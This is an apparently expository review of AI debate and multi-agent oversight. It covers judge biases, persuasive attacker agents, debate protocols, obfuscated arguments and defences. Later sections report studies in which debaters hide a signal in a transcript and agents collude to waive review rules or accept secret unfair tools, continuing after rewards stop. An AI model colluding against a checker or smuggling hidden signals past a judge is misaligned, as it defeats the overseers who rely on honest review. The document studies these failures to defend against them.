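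Yin and colleagues also tested confidence and apparent authority, using questions that invite common misconceptions. When the wrong answer sounded certain and the right one hesitant, all three models, including the smaller Gemma 4 26B, still chose correctly at least 92% of the time. When the wrong answer came with invented citations and scholarly language, Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 51.0%. False authority misled all three models more often than a confident tone did, but no opponent was present to point out that the cited sources did not exist.

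There is less evidence from whole debates. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025), models judged 51 debates, most of them between a person and a model. On average, they named the second speaker as winner 62% of the time, compared with 37% for human annotators, who often called a draw. The second speaker was usually a model, so the judges may have been responding to its writing rather than to the speaking order. The models chose the side to which they had given more points for its arguments in only 55% of their verdicts, compared with 73% for the human annotators. A judge's scores are a poor explanation of its verdict if the two conflict this often.

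If a system sends only uncertain verdicts to a person for review, confident errors will escape review, so a designer may want to count them more heavily. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) does this by weighting each wrong verdict by the judge's stated confidence.

A judge also needs to be able to use what the debaters tell it. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its statements as claims to verify. How well the judge could solve the problems itself did not predict whether a critic would help. In the two pairings where the critic made no difference, the judges checked much less once a critic had spoken and tended to summarize its objections as testimony. Neither condition held in either pairing, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A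 designer can measure both before adopting a judge, by comparing the critic's accuracy with the judge's on known cases and by reading transcripts to see what the judge checked.

### One persuasive agent in a group

When a group of agents decides by majority vote, each agent judges the others' arguments, and an agent arguing for a wrong answer can try to persuade them. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with groups of three, in which one agent received a wrong answer and instructions to convince the other two. Over three rounds, the groups answered exam, medical and legal questions, and questions about common misconceptions.

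Between the first and last rounds, groups of GPT-3.5 agents lost 20 to 30 points of accuracy, depending on the test. Groups of GPT-4o agents lost about 6 points on two tests and gained on the other two, and their agreement with the attacker fell on all four. Adding agents or rounds gave little protection.

Amayuelas and colleagues also report that an attacker lowered the group's accuracy by between 10% and almost 40%. Part of such a drop can occur even if the attacker persuades no one. If three honest agents are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 78% of the time. If one is replaced with an agent that always votes for the same wrong answer, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 49% of the time, a drop of 29 points. The change in accuracy between rounds is a better measure of persuasion, because the attacker's vote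 is wrong in both rounds.

In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report almost the same range. In their experiments, one attacker lowered a group's accuracy by 10% to 40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents, adding rounds or putting simple warnings in the prompt did not reliably help. The attacks could become stronger when the attacker chose the best of several drafts or used retrieved documents, even poor ones, because this made flawed arguments look more credible. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in the earlier study is a reason to measure the effect on the models in use rather than rely on either range.

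Even without an attacker, an inaccurate agent can also influence the others. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models discussed photographs of leaves. Grok-4.20-Fast was among the least accurate of the three and changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning as the cause of 324 verdict changes. In a case like this, a designer who gives more weight to agents that persuade the others would reward stubbornness.

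*Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that models which reason at length before answering were harder to persuade, but became much more persuasive when others could read their reasoning. Their resistance to persuasion is a reason to use such a model as judge. It also makes sense to withhold the debaters' private reasoning from the judge, since seeing it could sway the verdict, though this would hide admissions like the one the critic made in the tree case.

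### Defences that researchers have tested

The simplest defence is to ask the judge twice, with the speeches in opposite orders, and accept the verdict only if it stays the same. Soumik tested this along with fixed criteria (five qualities, each scored from 1 to 5) and an instruction to reason step by step. The table shows accuracy on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer has superficial appeal.

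| Judge | Plain prompt | Swapped order | Fixed criteria | Step-by-step reasoning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

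Judging each pair twice, with the order swapped, lowered every judge's score, and Soumik advises against it on material of this kind. But the scores fell because Soumik recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts differed, and a tie is always wrong on a test where one answer is better. In a working system, the designer can respond to a tie by having a person review the case or by rewarding neither debater. Swapping is therefore useful for finding verdicts that depend on order, as long as the designer has a way to handle them. It works only for simultaneous debates.

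Step-by-step reasoning was the safest choice. It never lowered a score on LLMBar, and it reduced Claude Sonnet 4's formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.49. Fixed criteria made little difference, except that Llama did worse with them. On ordinary answer pairs, combining all three defences raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed.

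Yin and colleagues found that warning the judge in advance about appeals to authority raised accuracy in the authority test from 78.8% to 90.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 71.2% to 82.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 51.0% to 74.8% for Gemma. They also had the judge write a critique of its own verdict and then reconsider. This helped in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias, but it corrected only 28 of Opus's 106 errors in the authority test, while the warning corrected 62. In its critique, the judge often recognized that a citation was fake but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased.

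These gains may not carry over to debates. In the authority test, the invented citations always accompanied the wrong answer, so a judge could score perfectly by rejecting every answer that cited a source. In a debate, the honest side may have real sources, and a judge that distrusts all citations would penalize it. A fair test would put the suspicious feature on the right answer half the time, as Liu and colleagues did with their manipulations.

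A warning can also be unrealistically specific. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* found that a lead agent's instructions strongly affected whether it rejected a wrong solution from its adviser. Those instructions included a warning that the adviser would mislead it, whereas a debate judge does not know which side to distrust.

Soumik's review of earlier work cites one study in which panels of different models were more reliable judges, and another in which adding perspectives amplified some biases. A panel can average out biases that point in different directions, such as the opposite length preferences of Llama and Claude Sonnet 4, but not a preference that its members share, such as the one for formatting. An extreme case comes from the six models that screened debates for Liu and colleagues. Five of the six named the culprit in a plain debate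 about a missing school trophy, but all six named the innocent suspect in one version where the false side used jargon. The screening favored examples like this, but they show that a unanimous panel of models from three companies can be wrong for a shared reason.

### Defences that remain proposals

Liu and colleagues suggest giving human judges a checklist, so that they assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before choosing a side. Similar measures have made human judges' decisions more consistent in other settings, but nobody in this experiment used one. Participants who explained their verdicts by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This is weak support for directing people toward such evidence, because the difference depended heavily on the story. In the necklace case, people who relied on physical evidence such as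 the marks in the carpet did far better (85% against 25%), but in the case of a missing quarterback, those who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse. Relying on physical evidence also did not protect people from the manipulations, since they sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time.

Another option is to remove the feature from the speeches instead of asking the judge to ignore it. Soumik recommends putting answers into the same format before judging them. In a debate, the system could strip out formatting and enforce one length limit for both sides. This takes little effort, but it leaves jargon and fallacies in place. A neutral model could go further and rewrite both speeches in plain language, but it might lose a technical distinction that the case depends on.

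The defence closest to the original idea is an opponent told to name rhetorical tricks. Fiona's accuser might say, "The phrase 'concealment capacity' only means that the colonel had large pockets, as many people do." People chose a manipulated side less often when they had identified it as manipulated, which is weak evidence for this defence. The reports of bias in plain debates are a reason for caution. If a judge readily believes such accusations, the dishonest side has a reason to make false ones, and training would then amplify accusation as another style.

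A designer could test this defence by adding live opponents to Liu and colleagues' design. One group of judges would read debates in which the opponent answers the manipulated speech in its own way, and a second group would read debates in which the opponent is told to name the trick. A third group would read plain speeches whose opponents falsely claim to have found a trick. If naming tricks works, judges in the second group should shift less toward the manipulated side than those in the first, and false accusations should not help the opponents in the third.

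## Letting the judge check claims, and what checking leaves open

A judge who can check a claim doesn't need to rely as much on the confidence or style of the agent making it. Most judges can check very little, so the rules of the debate have to lead the agents to a claim the judge can check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One agent writes a long change to a program, and a critic claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first agent defends the value by tracing the function. The critic disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library (ready-made code that the program uses), and the first agent cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the production system runs a different version from the documented one. The judge can look up the version and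 settle the dispute without understanding the rest of the change.

As in the prime-counting example, the critic follows the error down to a claim that the judge can check. This works only if the author can't reinterpret earlier statements and the critic can tell which supporting claim is false.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported problems with both conditions after running debates between people on physics questions. Dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano's remedy for AI debaters is cross-examination, in which the opponent can ask a copy of the debater, saved when it made a statement, what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is in dispute, so it can't tailor its answer. Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for the second problem, that the critic may be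 unable to find the false claim.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 doubly-efficient protocols make the critic's task easier by requiring Alice to write out every step of her reasoning in enough detail for a person to check. Bob, the critic, reads all of it and names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. If Alice drafts a legal contract, for example, a human rater has to read only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

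They prove that, under suitable assumptions, this method can verify any polynomial-time computation with a number of human judgments that does not grow with the computation's length. Older theorems let a weak verifier check a single powerful prover, but they fail when the computation relies on human judgment, which the prover can consult but cannot reduce to a formula. Having two provers compete avoids this problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-prover protocols for computations of this kind, so a second debater may not always be necessary.

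People check disputed steps only during training. Afterward, the user accepts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw, so the user's protection depends on how well Bob has learned to object.

The requirement to write everything out is also the main limitation. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a version that people can check may be far too long for the model to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short. The agents then have to explore only one path through the argument and leave the rest unwritten, as in the code review, and the critic can fail to find a flaw.

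### Errors that neither side can find

An obfuscated argument has many steps and a flaw somewhere in them that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate, though both debaters may know that the conclusion is false.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that it is not prime but does not reveal the factors, and no known method could find them in a reasonable time on ordinary computers. In a slightly simplified version of their example, Alice falsely claims that the number is prime. She splits the numbers up to its square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Exactly one prime factor lies below the square root, so Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he has to guess which. Alice then splits the range he picks in two, and he guesses again. After about a thousand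 rounds, a single number remains. The judge divides RSA-2048 by it, finds that it is not a factor, and rules for Alice. To win, Bob needed to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this case to defeat a real debate, because Bob could explain that factoring is hard, so his failure to find a factor means little. They worry more about arguments that look like ordinary honest reasoning, and they give a recipe for making them. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and that the subclaim implies its answer, then defends both of those claims in the same way.

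An example from formal logic shows why this hides the error. Suppose F is false and A is equally likely to be true or false. Alice defends F with two statements, "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of them is false, because an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. She then splits both statements again using B and C, which are also equally likely to be true or false. In the table, the arrow means "if … then".

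| Case | The only false statement of the four |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | B → A |
| A false, B false | (B → A) → A |
| A true, C true | C → (A → F) |
| A true, C false | (C → (A → F)) → (A → F) |

Each of the four cases is equally likely. After ten levels of splitting, only one of the 1,024 statements is false, so a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find it true.

Barnes and Christiano constructed such arguments for all the physics questions they studied, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every claim. Honest arguments could be just as long. In two partly written examples, each argument already had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

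In both kinds of argument, the critic can say only that there is probably an error somewhere, which gives the judge little evidence unless the judge can test it. The critic may be right even when every step looks sound. If an argument needs 1,000 steps and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the whole argument has only a 37% chance. An honest debater may know from experience that an argument is suspicious but be unable to explain this to the judge.

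Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it stays correct unless many steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by such arguments. If a critic finds no error in a long chain of essential steps, that is therefore weak evidence that the chain is sound. A separate test of the conclusion, like the quick test on RSA-2048, can be more useful than further debate.

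### Asking the critic for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, so he no longer has to find the error. Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

The debate proceeds as follows.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small initial reward, which is larger on average the more probability Bob gave to her answer.
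2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and she breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. He can describe how they are related, for example by saying that exactly one is false.
4. The system rewards Alice if the new probabilities show that she was right about the direction of Bob's error.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities.

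The reward in each round is

w × s × (v − p)

where p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim and s is 1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. To find v, the system randomly draws answers to the subclaims from Bob's new probabilities. If those answers support the claim, v is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The weight w increases each round. The game is constant-sum.

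Suppose Bob gives a claim a 60% chance of being true, and Alice says this is too low. She breaks the claim into two subclaims that must both be true, and Bob gives a 90% chance that both are. Alice gains 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 on average, multiplied by the weight. If she had said 60% was too high, she would have lost the same amount.

The rules also remove the advantage of the factoring trick. Bob runs the quick test and gives a 0% chance that the number is prime. Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob says that exactly one range contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one, so each of her claims has a 90% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent with his first answer, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. She then picks a range and says that 90% is too low. If the judge could check that range, she would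 gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, so her average gain would be zero. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to pick the range himself and would have lost nine times out of ten.

### The stability assumption and what it buys

An honest Alice now has a harder task, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every step of a sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require her argument to be ρ-stable, meaning that whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of changing. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument.

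For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the claim, a critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favorable studies, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten essential steps is less stable. If one step is wrong and is equally likely to be any of the ten, each step has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion certainly fails, so ρ is 10.

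Two results follow for an argument with d levels of subclaims. An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim correctly, and whose argument is ρ-stable, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice might use, there is also a Bob who limits her average earnings to

P / ρ^(d+1) + η

where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. Alice therefore does best by answering almost every question correctly, provided that she knows the answers and can support them with stable arguments.

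The limit on a dishonest Alice holds even if her arguments are unstable, so instability can lead the protocol to reject a correct argument but not to reward a false one. The protocol is often a poor fit for mathematical proofs, because every step in a proof may be essential. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software verify the mathematical parts and using debate for claims supported by many pieces of uncertain evidence. In code review, the author could supply overlapping tests so that the case for the program doesn't depend on any single test.

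Heavy computation and small rewards limit how far the method can go. The computation Bob needs grows by a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten. The honest agent's guaranteed reward is only 1/4,096 with ρ = 4 and five levels. Training still benefits, because the debaters need on the order of 4⁵ = 1,024 debates to get a useful signal, whereas Bob would find a single hidden flaw about once in 100,000 debates if he had to choose among ten subclaims at random at each level.

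These theorems are about idealized agents, and they hold on average, not for every question. They show that a suitable Bob exists, but the proof constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers and "cannot be run", so training would have to find him some other way. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe the first end-to-end test of the protocol with reinforcement learning agents and a language model. The agents worked on reasoning tasks with long texts and verifiable answers. Guan and Hou designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions, yet they present the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives. The theorems therefore do not yet give reason to expect honest provers from ordinary training.

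### How a few checks can mislead

Even when claims are easy to check, a judge with a limited number of checks has to decide which claims to check and what the results mean. In an informal experiment that a researcher posted on a web forum in 2026, a few checks made the judge's verdicts worse.

The researcher used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and created 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one country's economy relative to its rival's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the description, debated each question three times, giving 318 debates. The judge, which could not read the description, was either another copy of that model or the smaller Llama 3 8B. The judge could query a fact-checker, also Llama 3.3 70B, about whether the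 description supported particular statements, and the fact-checker could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. The result for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates.

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

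The larger judge made more than four times as many mistakes with one or two checks as with none, a difference too large for chance to explain. The evidence for the smaller judge is weaker, since chance could explain its results with one and five checks. The perfect score with 20 checks doesn't show that many checks are better than none, because a judge with a 1.9% error rate would get all 39 debates right almost half the time.

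The researcher read the debates that the judges got right without checks but wrong with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the fact-checker had rejected a statement by the honest debater that was true or nearly true. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported that the government had paid but not whether there was a dispute, and the fact-checker answered "no" instead of "not addressed".

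In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, it had checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and taken the confirmation as support for that side. For example, the judge might confirm that the rival country kept control of the mountain passes during the blockade, which is true whichever economy gained. Almost any argument for a false conclusion includes some true statements, so the judge should learn little from confirming one it chose to check.

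In a well-designed debate, the agents' exchange shows the judge what to check. In the code review, it leads to the library version because the dispute depends on it. The experiment did not test this kind of check, since the judge chose what to check and the agents could not contest its choice or the result. A designer can ask the opponent to nominate the claim and ask both agents to say, before the check, what each possible result would imply. The judge should also not treat "not addressed" as evidence.

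Barnes and Christiano proposed a related remedy for arguments that make only true claims but have a misleading overall implication. Each round includes an extra question about which answer the claims best support, so the opponent can debate the claims' relevance instead of having to dispute one of the facts. This remedy would address the smaller judge's main problem, but the experiment did not try it. The experiment's models were also old by 2026, so a designer should repeat the test on newer ones and include a control with no checks.

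### Accurate arguments with a hidden purpose

A debater can also give the judge accurate claims and a correct verdict while pursuing another aim. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) calls this aim a latent objective. Suppose two debaters argue about whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. One of them, Alice, can prove this with evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms an impression of what caused the damage, which nobody debated.

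Holland and colleagues studied a simpler latent objective, revealing a hidden yes-or-no fact through choices that the rules leave open. They analyzed a version of the 2023 protocol for reasoning whose steps depend on varying human judgments. The reasoning has T steps, each with an outcome of 1 or 0. Alice claims that the final outcome has at least a two-thirds probability of being 1, and Bob disputes this.

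At each step, Alice reports the probability that the next outcome is 1, given the earlier outcomes. A random draw using that probability then determines the outcome. Both sides contribute to the draw, so neither can control it. Bob makes his own estimate and can challenge Alice's report. If he challenges it, the judge estimates the probability for that step from many fresh human judgments. Alice wins if her report is close enough to the judge's estimate and loses otherwise. If Bob never challenges her, the final outcome decides the debate.

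The allowed difference between Alice's report and the judge's estimate depends on K, which measures how strongly errors at individual steps can affect the final result. The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up to a whole number, and rejects Alice's report if the difference is at least 1/(4d). With K = 1, d is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. Bob challenges only if Alice's report differs from his own estimate by at least 1/300. The judge needs 192d² log 100 samples to settle one challenge, which is about 20 million when d is 150. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be too large to collect in practice.

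The judge must allow some tolerance because all three parties estimate probabilities from samples, and Alice can exploit it. In the bridge debate, she could raise every reported probability by a tiny amount Δ if maintenance was neglected and lower it by Δ if it was not. Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is below 1/(16d), or 1/2,400 when K = 1, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the reasoning itself ends in 1. The limit on Δ is lower than the judge's tolerance because sampling error uses up part of that tolerance.

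One biased report reveals almost nothing, but the effect adds up over many reports. Suppose each step would have a 50% chance of ending in 1 without the bias, and a reader who knows Alice's scheme counts the 1s. The table shows what happens when Δ is just under 1/2,400.

| Steps | Average shift in the number of 1s | Standard deviation from chance | Reader guesses the hidden fact correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
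| 576 | 0.24 | 12 | 51% |
| 57,600 | 24 | 120 | 58% |
| 5,760,000 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 98% |

The shift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. The theorem gives the same pattern, with the information revealed growing at least in proportion to Δ²T until little uncertainty about the hidden fact remains. Doubling the bias therefore cuts the number of steps needed to a quarter.

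The theorem measures how much the transcript reveals to a reader who can decode it. It does not show that a human judge would notice the signal or be influenced by it. In this form, the signal is a greater concern when another AI agent, or anyone else who knows the scheme, reads the transcript.

### Checking for a persistent bias

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge Alice's last W reports together. The judge estimates the probability at each of those steps, then averages the differences between Alice's reports and its own estimates. Averaging mostly cancels honest errors, which fall on both sides, but leaves any constant bias in place. Alice loses if the average difference is at least 1/(4d√W) in either direction.

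They prove that this check catches a constant bias of 1/(d√W) or more, leaving Alice at most a 1 in 150 chance of winning. An honest Alice with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time. When d is 150, catching a bias of 1/2,400 requires a W of 256. The judge must then sample all 256 steps and take more samples at each one than in an ordinary challenge. The total is about 11 billion samples, more than 500 times as many as an ordinary challenge needs. The work Alice and Bob do at each step does not change.

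Alice could also easily evade the check by changing her scheme. She could raise one report and lower the next when the hidden fact is true, and do the reverse when it is false. The biases would cancel in the average, but a reader who knew the pattern could still work out the fact. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied and does not make the transcript confidential.

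They also suggest limiting the length of debates, restricting who can read the transcripts and changing how precisely agents report probabilities. Each change could also affect correctness. For example, if Alice rounded her reports to the nearest percentage point, the rounding alone could introduce an error of half a point, three times the judge's tolerance when K = 1.

Holland and colleagues did not test any language models, so it is unknown how readily a trained debater would learn to do this. A designer could start by testing the ordinary-language version of the problem with two groups of judges. One group would read a debate about the bridge in which Alice has secret instructions to blame poor maintenance, and the other would read a debate in which she has none. Both groups would then say what they think caused the damage. If they agree that the bridge is unsafe but differ on the cause,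 Alice has influenced them in a way that their verdicts do not reveal.

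## Preventing collusion between agents meant to oppose or check each other

An agent that can hide a signal in a transcript could use it to coordinate with another agent. Agents can come to agree through conformity alone, without gaining anything, but they usually start to collude because they benefit from it. A designer can therefore start by identifying what two opposed agents could gain from working together.

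### What colluders could gain

In a strictly constant-sum game between two agents, any plan that helps one hurts the other equally, so the other has no reason to go along with it. Both can gain from colluding only if something outside the game is at stake. The agents may share a goal that the rewards leave out, such as hiding a fact from their overseer. The designer may reward them for agreeing. They may also meet repeatedly, with something besides the verdict at stake each time. For example, if searching for evidence takes effort, two debaters who both stop searching save that effort and can still win half the time.

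In repeated play, each debater is tempted to break the agreement, because it could search in secret and win the round. This illustration shows when an agreement survives the temptation. A win pays 1 and a loss pays 0. Colluders share the wins equally, so each earns 0.5 a round on average, plus an outside gain g. A debater who defects wins one round and earns 1. The other debater then stops cooperating for good, and both earn 0.5 a round from honest play. Let δ be the weight that a debater puts on the next round compared with the current one, where 0 means that it ignores the future and 1 means that both rounds count equally. Colluding in every round is worth

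(0.5 + g) / (1 − δ)

and defecting now is worth

1 + 0.5δ / (1 − δ)

Collusion holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 2g. The debaters must give the next round a weight of at least 0.8 if the outside gain is 0.1, and at least 0.98 if it is 0.01. With no outside gain, the required weight is 1, so collusion fails if they discount the future at all.

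A designer can therefore reduce the outside gain or make future rounds matter less to the debaters, for example by changing partners between rounds. If a debater gives the next round a weight of 0.95 but has only a 70% chance of meeting the same partner in it, the effective weight is about 0.67, which is too low to sustain collusion for a gain of 0.1.

A constant sum protects against collusion only when there are two agents. If four agents compete for a fixed prize, two of them can ally and take the other two's share.

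### Rivals who accept an unfair advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether models would form such alliances in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, a player lays cards face down and claims they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and losing a challenge brings a player closer to elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river. Players can also freeze a neighbor for five steps.

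Zeng and Rudzicz offered one player a secret tool, either a private message channel or a series of private hints about strategy. If the player accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also accepted. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players, and players faced no penalty for refusing. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time.

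The other two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every standard offer, but their answers changed with the wording, as the table of acceptance rates shows.

| Wording of the offer | Qwen, channel | Qwen, hints | Claude, channel | Claude, hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret and unfair | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Neutral: private, with no mention of unfairness or opponents | 58% | 90% | 100% | 49% |
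| Standard offer without the word "unfair" | 0% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard offer, but not from the game's designer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Raises ethical concerns | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the offer when it was worded neutrally. A designer who tests only with offers labelled as unfair may therefore mistake a reaction to the label for a refusal to collude. Someone who wanted the agents to collude would have no reason to include the label.

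Raising ethical concerns cut acceptance to 16% or less in all the larger models, but three of the four smallest still accepted at least 55% of the time. The task's stated aim also mattered for some models. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximize survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, although it still always accepted the channel. All eight open-weight models behaved as before.

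Many alliances also failed to form because the invited partner refused. When GPT-4.1 accepted the hints, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to a working alliance. This is some reason to mix models, but the invitations to Claude followed the standard offer, and Claude might have accepted neutrally worded ones.

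Four small models then played the games with the tools. In Liar's Bar, players who had the private channel challenged 30.7% of claims, down from 97.6%, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points a game. Zeng and Rudzicz found promises not to challenge each other in 74% of the private messages. The hints also reduced challenges, but they told players to leave their partner's claims alone, so that result shows only that the players followed the advice. The channel gave no such advice, so its results are better evidence that the models worked out how to collude on their own.

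### Reviewers who waive a rule

Agents that check each other's work can have much less reason not to collude than rivals in a game. Rzeczpospolita's *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują, tym mocniej wykazują*, a Polish newspaper report, describes an experiment from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026), in which pairs of agents worked through ten rounds of tasks such as testing Python code and querying databases. After each round, each agent accepted or rejected its partner's work, but the rules allowed it to accept only after seeing the complete log of its partner's actions. The logs averaged 5,289 characters, while agents could send only 200 characters in a message and 1,000 in a whole exchange. They could not share the complete logs, so the rules required them to reject everything.

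Both agents earned points whenever a verdict matched the true quality of the work. The agents did between 85% and 94% of their tasks correctly, so the rewards favored accepting. Across ten models, both agents accepted work without the log at least once in 94% of the sequences. They did so in 66% of all rounds, and this became their normal practice in 79% of the sequences.

The models came to collude in different ways. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents usually discussed the problem and openly agreed to accept. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent typically accepted first and earned points, and the other then lowered its standard. Claude Opus 4.6 agents most often decided separately to ignore the rule. A monitor that looks for an explicit agreement would therefore miss much of this collusion.

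The reward scheme explains why collusion was so common. Each agent earned 10 points when its own verdict was right and another 10 when its partner's was right, so the two always earned the same amount and neither could gain by exposing the other. If agents do 90% of their work correctly, two agents that accept everything earn 18 points each per round on average, while two that obey the rule and reject everything earn 2.

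### What ended collusion and what did not

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, used the same environment to test ways to stop collusion that has already begun. The agents, Alice and Bob, checked whether Python functions met their specifications. Cahyono let each pair play with the reward in place until both agents had accepted without the log for the second time, then saved everything they remembered. He restarted each pair from that point several times, changing one condition each time, so that he could compare the pair with itself. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted, for 15 pairs for each of three models.

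| What changed | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained fine of 10 points for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same fine with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| New partner, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
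| New partner, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Memory of both wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Memory of both wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the behavior, but the behavior continued after the reward stopped. One Gemini agent noted in its private reasoning that accepting had earned rewards before and no longer did, said it was "torn", and accepted. Cahyono also took the same pairs at an earlier point, when they had mostly been rejecting, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. Nearly all of them immediately accepted, so a simple habit of repeating past verdicts does not explain why they kept accepting after the rewards stopped.

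The fine was also too small to remove the shared gain. Suppose again that agents do 90% of their work correctly, and that the fine falls on the agent that accepts. Two agents that accept everything each earn 8 points per round (18 minus 10), compared with 2 for obeying the rule. An agent could earn 10 by rejecting while its partner kept accepting, so the fine created some conflict between them, but the gain from rejecting was only 2 points. For joint acceptance to earn less than joint rejection, the fine would have to exceed 16 points, or 160 if the designer could check only one verdict in ten. Even a large enough fine might not work on agents that largely ignore rewards, as these agents did when the reward stopped.

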